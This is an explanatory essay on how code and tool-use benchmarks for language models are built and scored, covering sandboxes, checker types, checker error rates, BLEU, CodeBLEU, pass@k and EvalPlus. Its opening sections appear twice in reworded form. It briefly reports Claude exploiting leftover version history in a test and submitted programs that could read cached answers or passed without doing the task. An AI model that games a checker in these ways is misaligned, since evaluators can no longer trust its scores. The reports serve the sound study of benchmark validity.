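# Generated and execution-checked benchmarks for code and tool use by language models

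## How a benchmark task is built and how an answer is checked

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress. In a coding benchmark, the model writes or repairs programs. In a tool-use benchmark, it calls functions supplied by the benchmark's builders, for instance to look up an order or book a flight. A model that works through many such steps in a row is called an agent. The value of the scores depends largely on where the builders get the tasks and how they check the answers. Neither choice has a standard method yet. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that the US standards institute published in January 2026, consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

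### The parts of a task

Most current coding and tool-use tasks have four parts: a description of what to do, a starting environment, a reference answer and a checker that decides whether an answer passes. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 87 such tasks to test whether written packages of know-how help agents. A person writes each instruction. The environment is a container, a sealed-off system with the files and software the task needs. The reference answer is a worked solution, and the checker is a set of Python tests that return pass or fail. The agent gets the instruction and the container but cannot see the solution or the tests.

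A sealed environment of this kind, called a sandbox, keeps faulty code from damaging the machine it runs on. It also lets every attempt start from the same state, provided that the builders clean up properly between attempts. Li and colleagues build a fresh container for each attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left over from earlier attempts. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite a worse case in which KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing code for graphics processors, left the correct results in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them.

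The reference answer also tests the checker. If a solution known to work fails, some part of the task is broken. *FACET* (2026), a method for generating command-line tasks automatically, also checks that an unsolved task fails. The checker first runs in an untouched container, where it must return 0, and then in another clean container after the reference solution has run, where it must return 1. If either test fails, the system looks for the fault in the instruction, environment, solution or checker, repairs it and repeats the procedure, for up to five rounds.

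These trials are useful and take little effort, but they cover only two cases: doing nothing, and one particular solution. A checker can pass both and still reject a different correct solution or accept a plausible wrong one. The reference answer may also be wrong. Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, found incorrect reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular set of hand-written Python problems. Later versions inherited the errors because their makers ran those solutions to get the expected results for new tests.

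### Three kinds of checker

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, use an exercise about counting elderly passengers. In a simplified version, the task is to return how many numbers in a list called `ages` are strictly greater than 60. Suppose the reference answer is `sum(age > 60 for age in ages)` and a model writes `sum(age>60 for age in ages)`.

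An *exact match* passes an answer only if its text equals the reference answer. The example answer fails because two spaces are missing. A *structure match* parses both texts and compares their parts. Parsing removes the spaces and leaves the same sum over the same comparison in both texts, so the answer passes. An *execution check* runs the answer and inspects its output or effects. Given the list 72, 65, 30, the code correctly returns 2, so it passes again.

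Suppose the model had written `len([a for a in ages if a > 60])`, which builds a list of the qualifying ages and takes its length. This does the same job as the reference but has different parts, so the exact match and the structure match both fail it, and only the execution check correctly accepts it.

Structure matching works better on tool calls, which have few parts. If the reference is `book_table(name="Lee", people=4)`, a checker that compares the function name and each argument will accept the two arguments in either order. For longer tool-use tasks, builders often ignore the calls and compare the final state of the environment with a target state. This is a final-state check, one form of execution check. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but it passes only if the reservation exists in the database.

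Comparing programs as text is difficult because many valid programs can satisfy the same description, a problem called program aliasing. In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) wanted to score programs without running them, partly so that the score could also serve as a training signal. They tried to reduce aliasing by restricting the language. Their programs are graphs of prefabricated blocks with little room for loops or recursion, so each task has more or less one obvious solution. They conceded that ordinary Python or JavaScript is hard to judge this way without testing, and most coding benchmarks ask for ordinary code.

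Exact match is still common. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found that 81.3% used exact match at least in part and 40.7% used nothing else. Many of those benchmarks contain multiple-choice questions, for which comparing the chosen letter with the correct one is adequate.

### Semantic correctness, and why tests only sample it

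An answer is *semantically correct* if it does what the task requires on every permitted input, however it is written. When the reference answer is right and the task fixes a single output for each input, checking this means checking whether the answer behaves like the reference on those inputs. Sharma and David call two programs equivalent when they behave identically on all possible inputs, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

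No procedure can always decide whether a program is equivalent to the reference answer. For any program P, one can build a program Q that first runs P to its end and then returns whatever the reference would return. Q behaves like the reference if P stops, and never returns anything if P runs forever. A procedure that could always decide whether Q is equivalent to the reference could therefore always decide whether P stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Henry Gordon Rice later generalised the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

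Proofs are still possible in particular cases. If the range of inputs is small enough, one can try them all. Sharma and David use symbolic execution, which replaces concrete inputs with symbols and collects the conditions under which each path through the code runs. They then search for an input on which two programs behave differently, but only to a set depth. A benchmark has to score whatever answer a model produces, so its builders usually use tests instead, each pairing an input from a finite list with an expected result.

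Tests check a program on only some of its possible inputs, so they can miss mistakes. If the model in the example above writes `>=` in place of `>`, its code still returns 2 for the list 72, 65, 30. Only a list containing the number 60 exposes the mistake. Adding inputs helps only if some of them expose mistakes that the existing ones miss. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu, a function that returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A program that always returns zero would pass any number of tests on random negative inputs. Zhu and colleagues estimate that inadequate random testing led KernelBench to overstate agents' ability to write correct code by 31 percentage points.

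These gaps seem to be a bigger problem than incorrect tests. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reports an expert review of machine-written unit tests, which are small tests of single functions. The reviewers judged 53.6% of the tests correct but incomplete, and only 21% both correct and complete.

A checker can pass a wrong answer (a *false acceptance*) or fail a correct one (a *false rejection*). Exact match produces mostly false rejections. Execution checks can produce both. For example, a test may reject a correct answer because it depends on something missing from the task description, such as a file's location. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grading rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed the grading and some ambiguous tasks and gave the model a less restrictive framework,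 so the grading errors explain only part of the increase.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 checker defects found while building and auditing one suite of software tasks. Of these, 24 caused false rejections and 2 caused false acceptances. I would not generalize from this ratio, because people are more likely to notice a good solution that fails than a bad one that passes.

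## How a benchmark task is built and how an answer is checked

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress. In a coding benchmark, the model writes or repairs programs. In a tool-use benchmark, it calls functions supplied by the benchmark's builders, for instance to look up an order or book a flight. A model that works through many such steps in a row is called an agent. The value of the scores depends largely on where the builders get the tasks and how they check the answers. Neither choice has a standard method yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments from the US standards institute, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

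### The parts of a task

Most current coding and tool-use tasks have four parts: an instruction, a starting environment, a reference answer and a checker that decides whether an answer passes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the 87 tasks in *SkillsBench* this way to test whether written packages of know-how help agents. A person writes each instruction. The environment is a container, a sealed-off system with the files and software the task needs. The reference answer is a worked solution, and the checker is a set of Python tests that return pass or fail. The agent gets the instruction and the container but can't see the solution or the tests.

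A sealed environment of this kind, or sandbox, keeps faulty code from damaging the machine it runs on. It also gives every attempt the same starting conditions, if the builders clean up properly. Li and colleagues build a fresh container for each attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests without that separation, in which the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite a worse case in KernelBench, a benchmark for writing graphics-processor code, which left the correct results in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them.

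The reference answer is also used to test the checker. If a solution known to work fails, some part of the task is broken. *FACET* (2026), a method for generating command-line tasks automatically, also tests whether the checker fails when no work has been done. The checker must return 0 in an untouched container, and then 1 in another clean container after the reference solution has run there. If either trial fails, the system looks for the fault in the instruction, environment, solution or checker, repairs it and repeats the whole procedure, for up to five rounds.

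These trials take little effort and are worth running, but they cover only two cases, doing nothing and one particular solution. A checker can pass both and still reject a different correct solution or accept a plausible wrong one. The reference answer may also be wrong. Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, found incorrect reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular set of hand-written Python problems. Later versions inherited the errors because their makers ran those solutions to get expected results for new tests.

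### Three kinds of checker

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, use an exercise about counting elderly passengers. In a simplified version, the task is to return how many numbers in a list called `ages` are greater than 60. Suppose the reference answer is `sum(age > 60 for age in ages)` and a model writes `sum(age>60 for age in ages)`.

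An *exact match* passes an answer only if its text equals the reference answer. The example answer fails because it is missing two spaces. A *structure match* parses both texts and compares their parts. The example passes because parsing discards spaces, leaving the same sum over the same comparison in both texts. An *execution check* runs the answer and inspects its output or effects. The example also passes this check, because it correctly returns 2 for the list 72, 65, 30.

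Now suppose the model had written `len([a for a in ages if a > 60])`, which builds a list of the qualifying ages and takes its length. This gives the same result as the reference, so it passes the execution check, but its parts differ from the reference, so the exact match and the structure match both wrongly reject it.

Structure matching works better on tool calls, which have few parts. If the reference is `book_table(name="Lee", people=4)`, a checker that compares the function name and each argument will accept the two arguments in either order. For longer tool-use tasks, builders often check what the calls changed instead of the calls themselves. In Anthropic's example, an agent that says it has booked a flight is judged by whether the reservation exists in the database. This is a final-state check, a form of execution check that compares the state of the environment at the end of the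 task with a target state.

Comparing programs as text is difficult because many valid programs satisfy the same description, a problem called program aliasing. In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) wanted to score programs without running them, partly so that the score could also serve as a training signal. They tried to reduce aliasing by restricting programs to graphs of prefabricated blocks, with little room for loops or recursion, so that a task has more or less one obvious solution. They conceded that ordinary Python or JavaScript code, which most coding benchmarks ask for, may be hard to judge this way without testing.

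Exact match is still common. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found that 81.3% used exact match at least in part and 40.7% used it alone. Many of those benchmarks contain multiple-choice questions, for which it is enough to compare the chosen letter with the correct one.

### Semantic correctness, and why tests only sample it

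An answer is *semantically correct* if it does what the task requires on every permitted input, however it is written. When the reference answer is right and the task allows only one output for each input, checking this means checking whether the answer and the reference behave the same on those inputs. Sharma and David call two programs equivalent when they behave identically on all possible inputs. No general procedure can decide whether any two programs are equivalent.

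No procedure can always decide whether a program is equivalent to the reference answer. For any program P, we can build a program Q that first runs P to its end and then returns whatever the reference answer would return. Q behaves exactly like the reference if P stops, and never returns anything if P runs forever. A procedure that could always decide whether Q is equivalent to the reference could therefore always decide whether P stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Henry Gordon Rice later generalised the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

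It is still possible to prove that two programs are equivalent in particular cases, for example when the range of inputs is small enough to try them all. Sharma and David use symbolic execution, which replaces concrete inputs with symbols and collects the conditions under which each path through the code runs. They then search, only to a set depth, for an input on which the two programs behave differently. A benchmark has to score whatever a model produces, so its builders usually rely on tests, which are finite lists of inputs with expected results.

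Tests check a program on only some of its possible inputs, so they can miss errors. If the model in the example above writes `>=` in place of `>`, its code still returns 2 for the list 72, 65, 30. Only a list containing the number 60 exposes the mistake. Adding inputs helps only if some of them trigger the error. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu, a function that returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A program that always returns zero will pass any number of tests on random negative inputs. They estimate that inadequate random testing led KernelBench to overstate agents' ability to write correct code by 31 percentage points.

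Such gaps seem to be a bigger problem than incorrect tests. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reports an expert review of machine-written unit tests, which are small tests of single functions. The reviewers judged 53.6% of them correct but incomplete, and only 21% correct and complete.

A checker can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* is a wrong answer that passes, and a *false rejection* is a correct answer that fails. Exact match produces mostly false rejections. Execution checks can produce both. For example, a test may reject a correct answer because it depends on something the description never mentioned, such as a file's location. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grading rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed the grading and some ambiguous tasks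 and gave the model a less restrictive framework, so the grading fixes account for only part of the increase.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 checker defects found while building and auditing one suite of software tasks. Of these, 24 caused false rejections and 2 caused false acceptances. The ratio may not hold elsewhere, because people are more likely to notice a good solution that fails than a bad one that passes. The most serious defect was a false acceptance in which the checker for a fluid-flow simulation task gave full marks to a 134-line program that simulated nothing and only evaluated formulas printed in the task's specification.

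### Where tasks come from, and how to compare designs

Tasks have three main origins. People write hand-made tasks, builders extract mined tasks from existing projects, and a program or a model produces generated tasks. Any of these can go with any kind of checker:

| Origin | Checker compares text or structure | Checker runs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | An expert writes a question and a database query; the checker compares the model's query with the expert's | SkillsBench, by Li and colleagues |
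| Mined | The builders remove a line from a public project; the checker compares the model's line with the original | The builders take a bug report from a public project; the checker runs the project's tests |
| Generated | A program fills a template with random numbers and stores the answer; the checker compares the two strings | *FACET* |

Execution checks are easier to build for some tasks than for others. A mined project often comes with its own tests, and a generator that starts from working code can run that code to get expected results, an approach called solution-first construction. But generated tasks are not always checked by execution. Bean and colleagues found model-generated items in 31.2% of benchmarks and exact match in 81.3%. Because those shares add up to 112.5%, at least 12.5% of the benchmarks had both, though not necessarily on the same items.

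Such designs can be compared on validity, scale and coverage. *Validity* is the degree to which passing shows the ability that the benchmark is said to measure, and failing shows its absence. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Outcome validity means that a positive result from the checker indicates success at the task. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability in question. The fluid-flow task shows that validity can fail even for honest answers. The three strongest models wrote real simulations, but their marks are not evidence that they can do so, because the task never required a simulation.

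*Scale* is the number of tasks a method yields for a given effort. Hand-made tasks take a lot of work. For SkillsBench, 142 contributors submitted 400 candidate tasks. A maintainer spent at least half an hour on each submission that passed the automatic filters, and 87 tasks remained. A generator can produce far more tasks using only computing time, if its output is sound.

*Coverage* is how much of the relevant range of tasks, inputs or tool combinations a benchmark exercises, and having many tasks does not guarantee it. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that students take without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A thousand more questions from that exam would still not test a model on harder arithmetic. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares five collections and finds that no two have the same profile of tasks.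 All five contain only Python tasks that involve fixing reported issues or adding features, so even their combined 2,487 tasks leave out other languages and changes that span several repositories.

### How checker errors distort a score

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are correct. Let a be the rate at which the checker passes correct answers, and b the rate at which it passes wrong ones. Then 1 − a is the rate of false rejection and b the rate of false acceptance. Of all the answers, a share p·a is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)·b is wrong and passes too. The reported rate is the sum:

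reported rate = p·a + (1 − p)·b = b + p·(a − b)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this for language models that grade other models' answers, but the same algebra applies to any checker that returns pass or fail.

If a checker accepts 90% of correct answers (a = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (b = 0.1), a model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. The checker multiplies every difference between models' true rates by a − b, here 0.8, so the 10-point gap becomes 8 points. A perfect model would score 90%, and a model that is always wrong would score 10%.

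Checker errors raise some scores and lower others. The reported rate equals the true rate at p = b / (1 − a + b), which is 50% for this checker. The checker overstates true rates below that point, reporting 20% as 26%, and understates those above it. Anyone who knows a and b can recover the true rate by computing (reported rate − b) / (a − b), which converts a reported 74% back to 80%.

In practice b is hard to measure, because this requires a set of answers that some other method has shown to be wrong. Audits more often start from answers that passed. For *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experts examined 216 bug fixes that had passed the tests but differed from the reference answer, and rejected 4 of them (1.85%). This is the share of passing answers that are wrong, which can be much lower than b. In the example above, 2 of every 74 passing answers from the 80% model are wrong, or 2.7%,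 although the checker passes 10% of wrong answers.

These calculations assume that a and b are the same for both models, and they may not be. An exact match will reject more correct answers from a model that tends to format them differently from the reference. If a falls to 0.75 for the 80% model and stays at 0.9 for the 70% model, they score 62% and 66%, which reverses their order. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that weaker models more often produce programs that pass HumanEval's original tests but fail a larger set. This suggests that b may be higher for weaker models, but some such difference would appear even if a and b were the same for both, because a weaker model produces more wrong answers that could pass. In the example with a at 0.9 for both models, wrong answers make up 4.5% of the 70% model's passing answers and 2.7% of the 80% model's.

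*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) offers more direct evidence. It estimates a − b separately for two models on the same biology questions. With one language model as the checker, a − b was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 points, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with one shared pair of error rates put it 33 points behind. A decent test suite should separate right answers from wrong ones far better than that checker did, so the size of the error will not carry over to coding benchmarks, but the ranking can still reverse wherever a checker treats two models' answers differently.

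## HumanEval: the same problems scored by text similarity, by hand-written tests and by generated tests

Researchers have scored solutions to HumanEval's problems by comparing text, running a few hand-written tests, and running hundreds of generated tests. The problems stayed the same, so the differences between the scores come almost entirely from the scoring method.

OpenAI released HumanEval in July 2021 along with Codex, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained further on public code. The benchmark has 164 Python problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. For each problem, the model gets the first line of a function and a short description, often with examples, and has to write the rest. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting positions from 0, so 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex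 had trained on a large share of GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and GitHub already held solutions to many existing exercises (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021).

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and GPT-3 solved none. Later models score much higher. In *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public table of test results, GPT-4o scores about 90% and o4-mini scores 99.3% on its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI stopped adding new models to the table in July 2025. CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 96.3% and GPT-5 at 95.1% in April 2026. It calls the benchmark largely saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to rank them. Small differences near the top also mean little because scores vary between evaluations. OpenAI's o3 has 87.4% in one of these tables and 94.8%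 in the other, and OpenAI warns that results depend on how the evaluator words the prompt.

HumanEval's problems can still distinguish between smaller models. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports scores from 34.1% to 78.0% for four code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests.

### How BLEU compares two programs

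Before HumanEval, researchers mostly scored generated code by comparing it with a reference answer. Many used BLEU, a measure from machine translation that gives partial credit for runs of text that match the reference.

Suppose the task is to add up the positive numbers in a list, and the reference answer is `sum(x for x in items if x > 0)`. A model writes the same line with `>=` in place of `>`. To compute BLEU, one first splits both lines into tokens, which here are names, numbers, brackets and symbols. Each line has 12. The next step is to take every run of one, two, three or four neighbouring tokens in the model's answer and count how many also occur in the reference:

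| Length of run | Runs in the answer | Also in the reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 12 | 11 | 0.917 |
| 2 tokens | 11 | 9 | 0.818 |
| 3 tokens | 10 | 7 | 0.700 |
| 4 tokens | 9 | 6 | 0.667 |

A run of tokens earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The reference contains `x` three times, so an answer consisting of `x` twelve times gets credit for only three of them. Without this cap, the answer would match perfectly on single tokens.

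BLEU then multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.769. It also penalises short answers, since a model could otherwise score well by writing only the few tokens most likely to match. When the answer's length in tokens, c, is no greater than the reference's length, r, BLEU multiplies the result by e^(1 − r/c). Both lines have 12 tokens, so the factor is 1 and the score is 76.9 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

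Replacing `>` with `>=` doesn't change the result, because it only adds zeros to the sum. Replacing it with `<` makes the program add up the negative numbers instead. For the list 3, 0, −2, the reference and the `>=` version both return 3, while the `<` version returns −2. But both versions get a BLEU score of 76.9, because each differs from the reference in the same single token and the score does not depend on what the new token means.

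A correct program can also score far lower than a wrong one. The line `sum(max(x, 0) for x in items)` turns each negative number into zero before adding, so its total is always right, but it scores only 28.2 because it shares few long runs of text with the reference.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem in real answers. They computed BLEU scores for the HumanEval programs that Codex had written, and compared the scores of programs that passed the tests with those of programs that failed. Wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones, and the two groups overlapped so heavily that no cut-off score could have separated them.

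### CodeBLEU and the case for comparing text

A year before HumanEval, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, had tried to adapt BLEU to programs. CodeBLEU is a weighted average of four scores:

- ordinary BLEU;
- a match on single tokens in which the language's keywords, such as `return`, count five times as much as other tokens;
- the share of the reference's syntax tree, the nested structure that a parser finds in a program, that also appears in the answer;
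- the share of the reference's data flow, the links that record which variable each value comes from, that also appears in the answer.

The data-flow score can catch errors that the other three miss. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a function that should end with `return y` ends with `return x`. It still scores 95.47 on BLEU, and its syntax tree fully matches the correct one because the comparison ignores names. The data flow differs because the returned value comes from a different variable.

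None of the four scores detects the `<` mistake. CodeBLEU drops the leaves of the syntax tree, including the comparison sign, and changing the sign doesn't affect which variable each value comes from. CodeBLEU therefore gives the harmless `>=` and the wrong `<` the same score, as BLEU does.

Ren and colleagues reported that CodeBLEU agreed with programmers' grades better than BLEU did, but later results were less favourable. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues, 2022) compared six text measures with programmers' grades for the helpfulness of short Python programs from five models. Codex and an older model had BLEU scores of 33.0 and 33.1, although the programmers gave them 59.9 and 40.1 points out of 100. Codex did lead on CodeBLEU, but three older models scored within about 1.3 points of each other on that measure, while their grades from programmers ranged from 26.7 to 40.1.

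Five models allow only ten comparisons, so Evtikhiev and colleagues made artificial models by replacing some of a model's answers with better or worse ones. CodeBLEU scores disagreed with the programmers' judgments on about 16.5% of the resulting pairs, and BLEU scores on about 18.0%. The figure was only about 8.5% for ChrF, a translation measure that counts shared runs of characters and ignores program structure. None of the six measures reliably identified the better model when the scores differed by less than five points.

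Most of these programs were a single line long, which leaves CodeBLEU little structure to compare. Evtikhiev and colleagues also tested longer programs that describe cards in the game Hearthstone. CodeBLEU did worst of the six metrics on these, disagreeing on 62.5% of pairs. That figure is less reliable because all the models in this comparison were derived from two originals of similar quality.

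The programmers in that study judged helpfulness without running the code. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, Dristi and Dwyer (2025) ran the code. They collected pairs of programs that do the same job at different speeds. They also made faulty copies of programs with a tool that introduces one small change, such as `==` for `!=`, and kept only copies whose output differed from the original's on all 1,000 generated inputs. On a scale of 0 to 1, CodeBLEU averaged 0.49 for the pairs that behave the same, 0.97 for the faulty copies and 0.17 for pairs of programs from two different tasks. So CodeBLEU gives low scores to programs that solve different problems, but on average it scores a faulty near-copy higher than a correct program written differently.

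Dristi and Dwyer chose those pairs to expose the weakness, and results on real answers are more mixed. *CONCUR* (2026) scored models' attempts at concurrent programs, in which several parts run at the same time. Correct programs had somewhat higher CodeBLEU scores than wrong ones, but the scores overlapped substantially. Two models that almost never passed still averaged 0.47 to 0.50, within the 0.45 to 0.58 range of most models. *PROBE* (2026), by contrast, reports that CodeBLEU broadly follows test results when whole models are compared. It compares each answer with every available reference and keeps the best match, which reduces the problem of program aliasing but can't remove it.

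Text measures remain popular and have practical advantages. Dristi and Dwyer counted 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU for evaluation. Comparing text takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and needs neither tests nor a sandbox. For HumanEval, Chen and colleagues had to build a sandbox with restricted network access, partly because public code includes malicious programs. Running code in many languages also means installing and maintaining all of them. *DevBench* (2026) reports text measures alongside test results, partly because text measures are fast and work across languages.

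Text measures can also rank answers that all fail the tests. Evtikhiev and colleagues give the example of a task to remove the empty values from a dictionary. One answer is nearly correct but has a stray closing bracket, and another only lists the dictionary's values. Both fail every test, though a programmer could fix the first in seconds. Because a pass rate counts all failing programs the same, it can stay near zero early in training while a model's programs are improving. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a method for training code models, uses CodeBLEU to follow training but never to choose between models.

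Text similarity seems suited to giving a rough idea of progress over many answers, but even a very high score is no evidence that a particular program works.

### Counting passes: the pass@k estimator

HumanEval's checker runs the tests and returns pass or fail. Chen and colleagues summarise the results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests, averaged over the problems. Pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate.

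One could measure pass@k by making exactly k attempts at each problem, but the result would vary a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues make more attempts than they need, 200 per problem for values of k up to 100. If n is the number of attempts and c the number that pass, their estimate for one problem is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all failed.

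Suppose a model makes five attempts and two of them pass. Three of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Using the pass rate of 0.4 to compute 1 − (1 − 0.4)² gives 0.64, which is too low because this formula allows for picking the same failed attempt twice.

The shortcut's error doesn't average out over many problems. If a model solves a problem half the time, its true pass@2 is 0.75. When it makes two attempts, both fail a quarter of the time, and both formulas give 0. Both pass another quarter of the time, and both formulas give 1. In the remaining half of cases, exactly one attempt passes, and the estimator gives 1 while the shortcut gives 0.75. The estimator therefore averages 0.75, the correct value, while the shortcut averages 0.625.

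Raising k, the number of attempts per problem, can greatly increase a score. Codex scored 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that EngGPT2's score rose from 45.2% to 92.0% with only eight attempts.

A high pass@k means that a model's k programs usually include a working one, but a user without tests still has to find it. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters using Codex-S, a variant of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. When the researchers used the tests to pick the best of 100 programs, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the program with the highest average probability per token under the model, it solved 44.5%.

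### EvalPlus: hundreds of generated tests for each problem

These figures are reliable only if fewer than ten tests per problem are enough to catch a wrong program. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) found that they often weren't. One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program converted its result to a set just before returning it, and Python sets don't keep their elements in sorted order. The program still passed all the original tests because the small sets in them happened to come out in the right order. Comparing the list [6, 8, 1] with itself exposed the mistake.

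Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a system that generates more tests for an existing benchmark. It first prompts ChatGPT with the reference answer, some of the existing test inputs and an instruction to write difficult or unusual ones. This produces about 30 inputs per problem, which serve as seeds for generating the rest. A language model is useful at this stage because some tasks need inputs of a special form, such as a palindrome, which a random generator would almost never produce. Using ChatGPT to write thousands of inputs would be too slow and expensive.

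A simple program therefore makes the rest by *type-aware mutation*, which means picking an input at random and changing it slightly in a way that suits its type. The program raises or lowers a number by 1, and it removes, repeats or alters part of a string. In a list, it removes or repeats an item, or adds an altered copy of one. It can also change nested values, such as one string in a list of strings. Each valid new input joins the pool and may be mutated later. EvalPlus aims to generate 1,000 more inputs per problem this way within an hour.

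Some of these changes produce inputs that the task doesn't allow. If a function expects a positive number, subtracting 1 from an input of 1 gives 0, for which the task specifies no answer, and a test on it could fail a correct program. Liu and colleagues prevent this with *input contracts*, short conditions such as `assert n > 0` that every input must meet. They wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 problems.

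EvalPlus runs the reference answer on each input to get the expected result, then checks whether the model's program returns the same thing. Faulty reference answers would make the new tests unreliable, so Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 and compared them with the originals. They found faults in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

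One of the ten was a function for checking dates. It should have rejected day numbers below 1 or above 30 in April, June, September and November. The programmer had left out a pair of brackets, and Python applies `and` before `or`, so the function rejected the 31st of every month. The error was harmless under the hand-written tests because none of them exposed it, but correct programs would have failed if EvalPlus had used the old function to produce expected results.

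The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1. (Liu and colleagues count 9.6 original tests per problem, while Chen and colleagues count 7.7; a few problems have over 100 random checks.) Scores fell for nearly all 26 models. The table shows five of them, scored on one answer per problem. Its last two columns are calculated from the scores, counting a program as wrong if it fails any test in the larger set.

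| Model | Original tests | With generated tests | Share of passing programs that were wrong | Share of wrong programs that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 14% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 13% | 27% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 12% | 24% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 6% | 13% |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% | 14% | 7% |

The last column is the false acceptance rate (b in the formula for checker errors). The original tests passed about half of GPT-4's wrong programs but only 7% of StarCoder's. This is evidence against the idea that b is higher for weaker models. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are often nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs, while many of a weak model's programs fail on any input. If so, a fixed set of tests will miss a growing share of errors as models improve.

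Liu and colleagues also report that the new tests changed the ranking, though the evidence for this is much weaker than for the fall in scores. With greedy decoding, in which a model always takes its most likely next token, ChatGPT was level with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ahead of Phind-CodeLlama on the original tests, but fell behind both on the larger set. WizardCoder's new lead over ChatGPT is only two problems out of 164, or 1.2 points, and Phind's is only six problems. With random sampling in the same study, the three models rank in the same order on both sets of tests, with Phind first, ChatGPT second and WizardCoder third.

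Extra attempts give a model more chances to write a correct program, but also more chances to write a wrong one that passes weak tests. For a fairly strong model, the first effect is larger. When generated tests were added, CodeLlama 34B dropped from 52.0% to 43.1% at pass@1 but only from 95.0% to 89.4% at pass@100. The much weaker GPT-Neo 2.7B dropped from 6.5% to 5.9% at pass@1, losing about 9% of its score, and from 20.7% to 16.8% at pass@100, losing about 19%.

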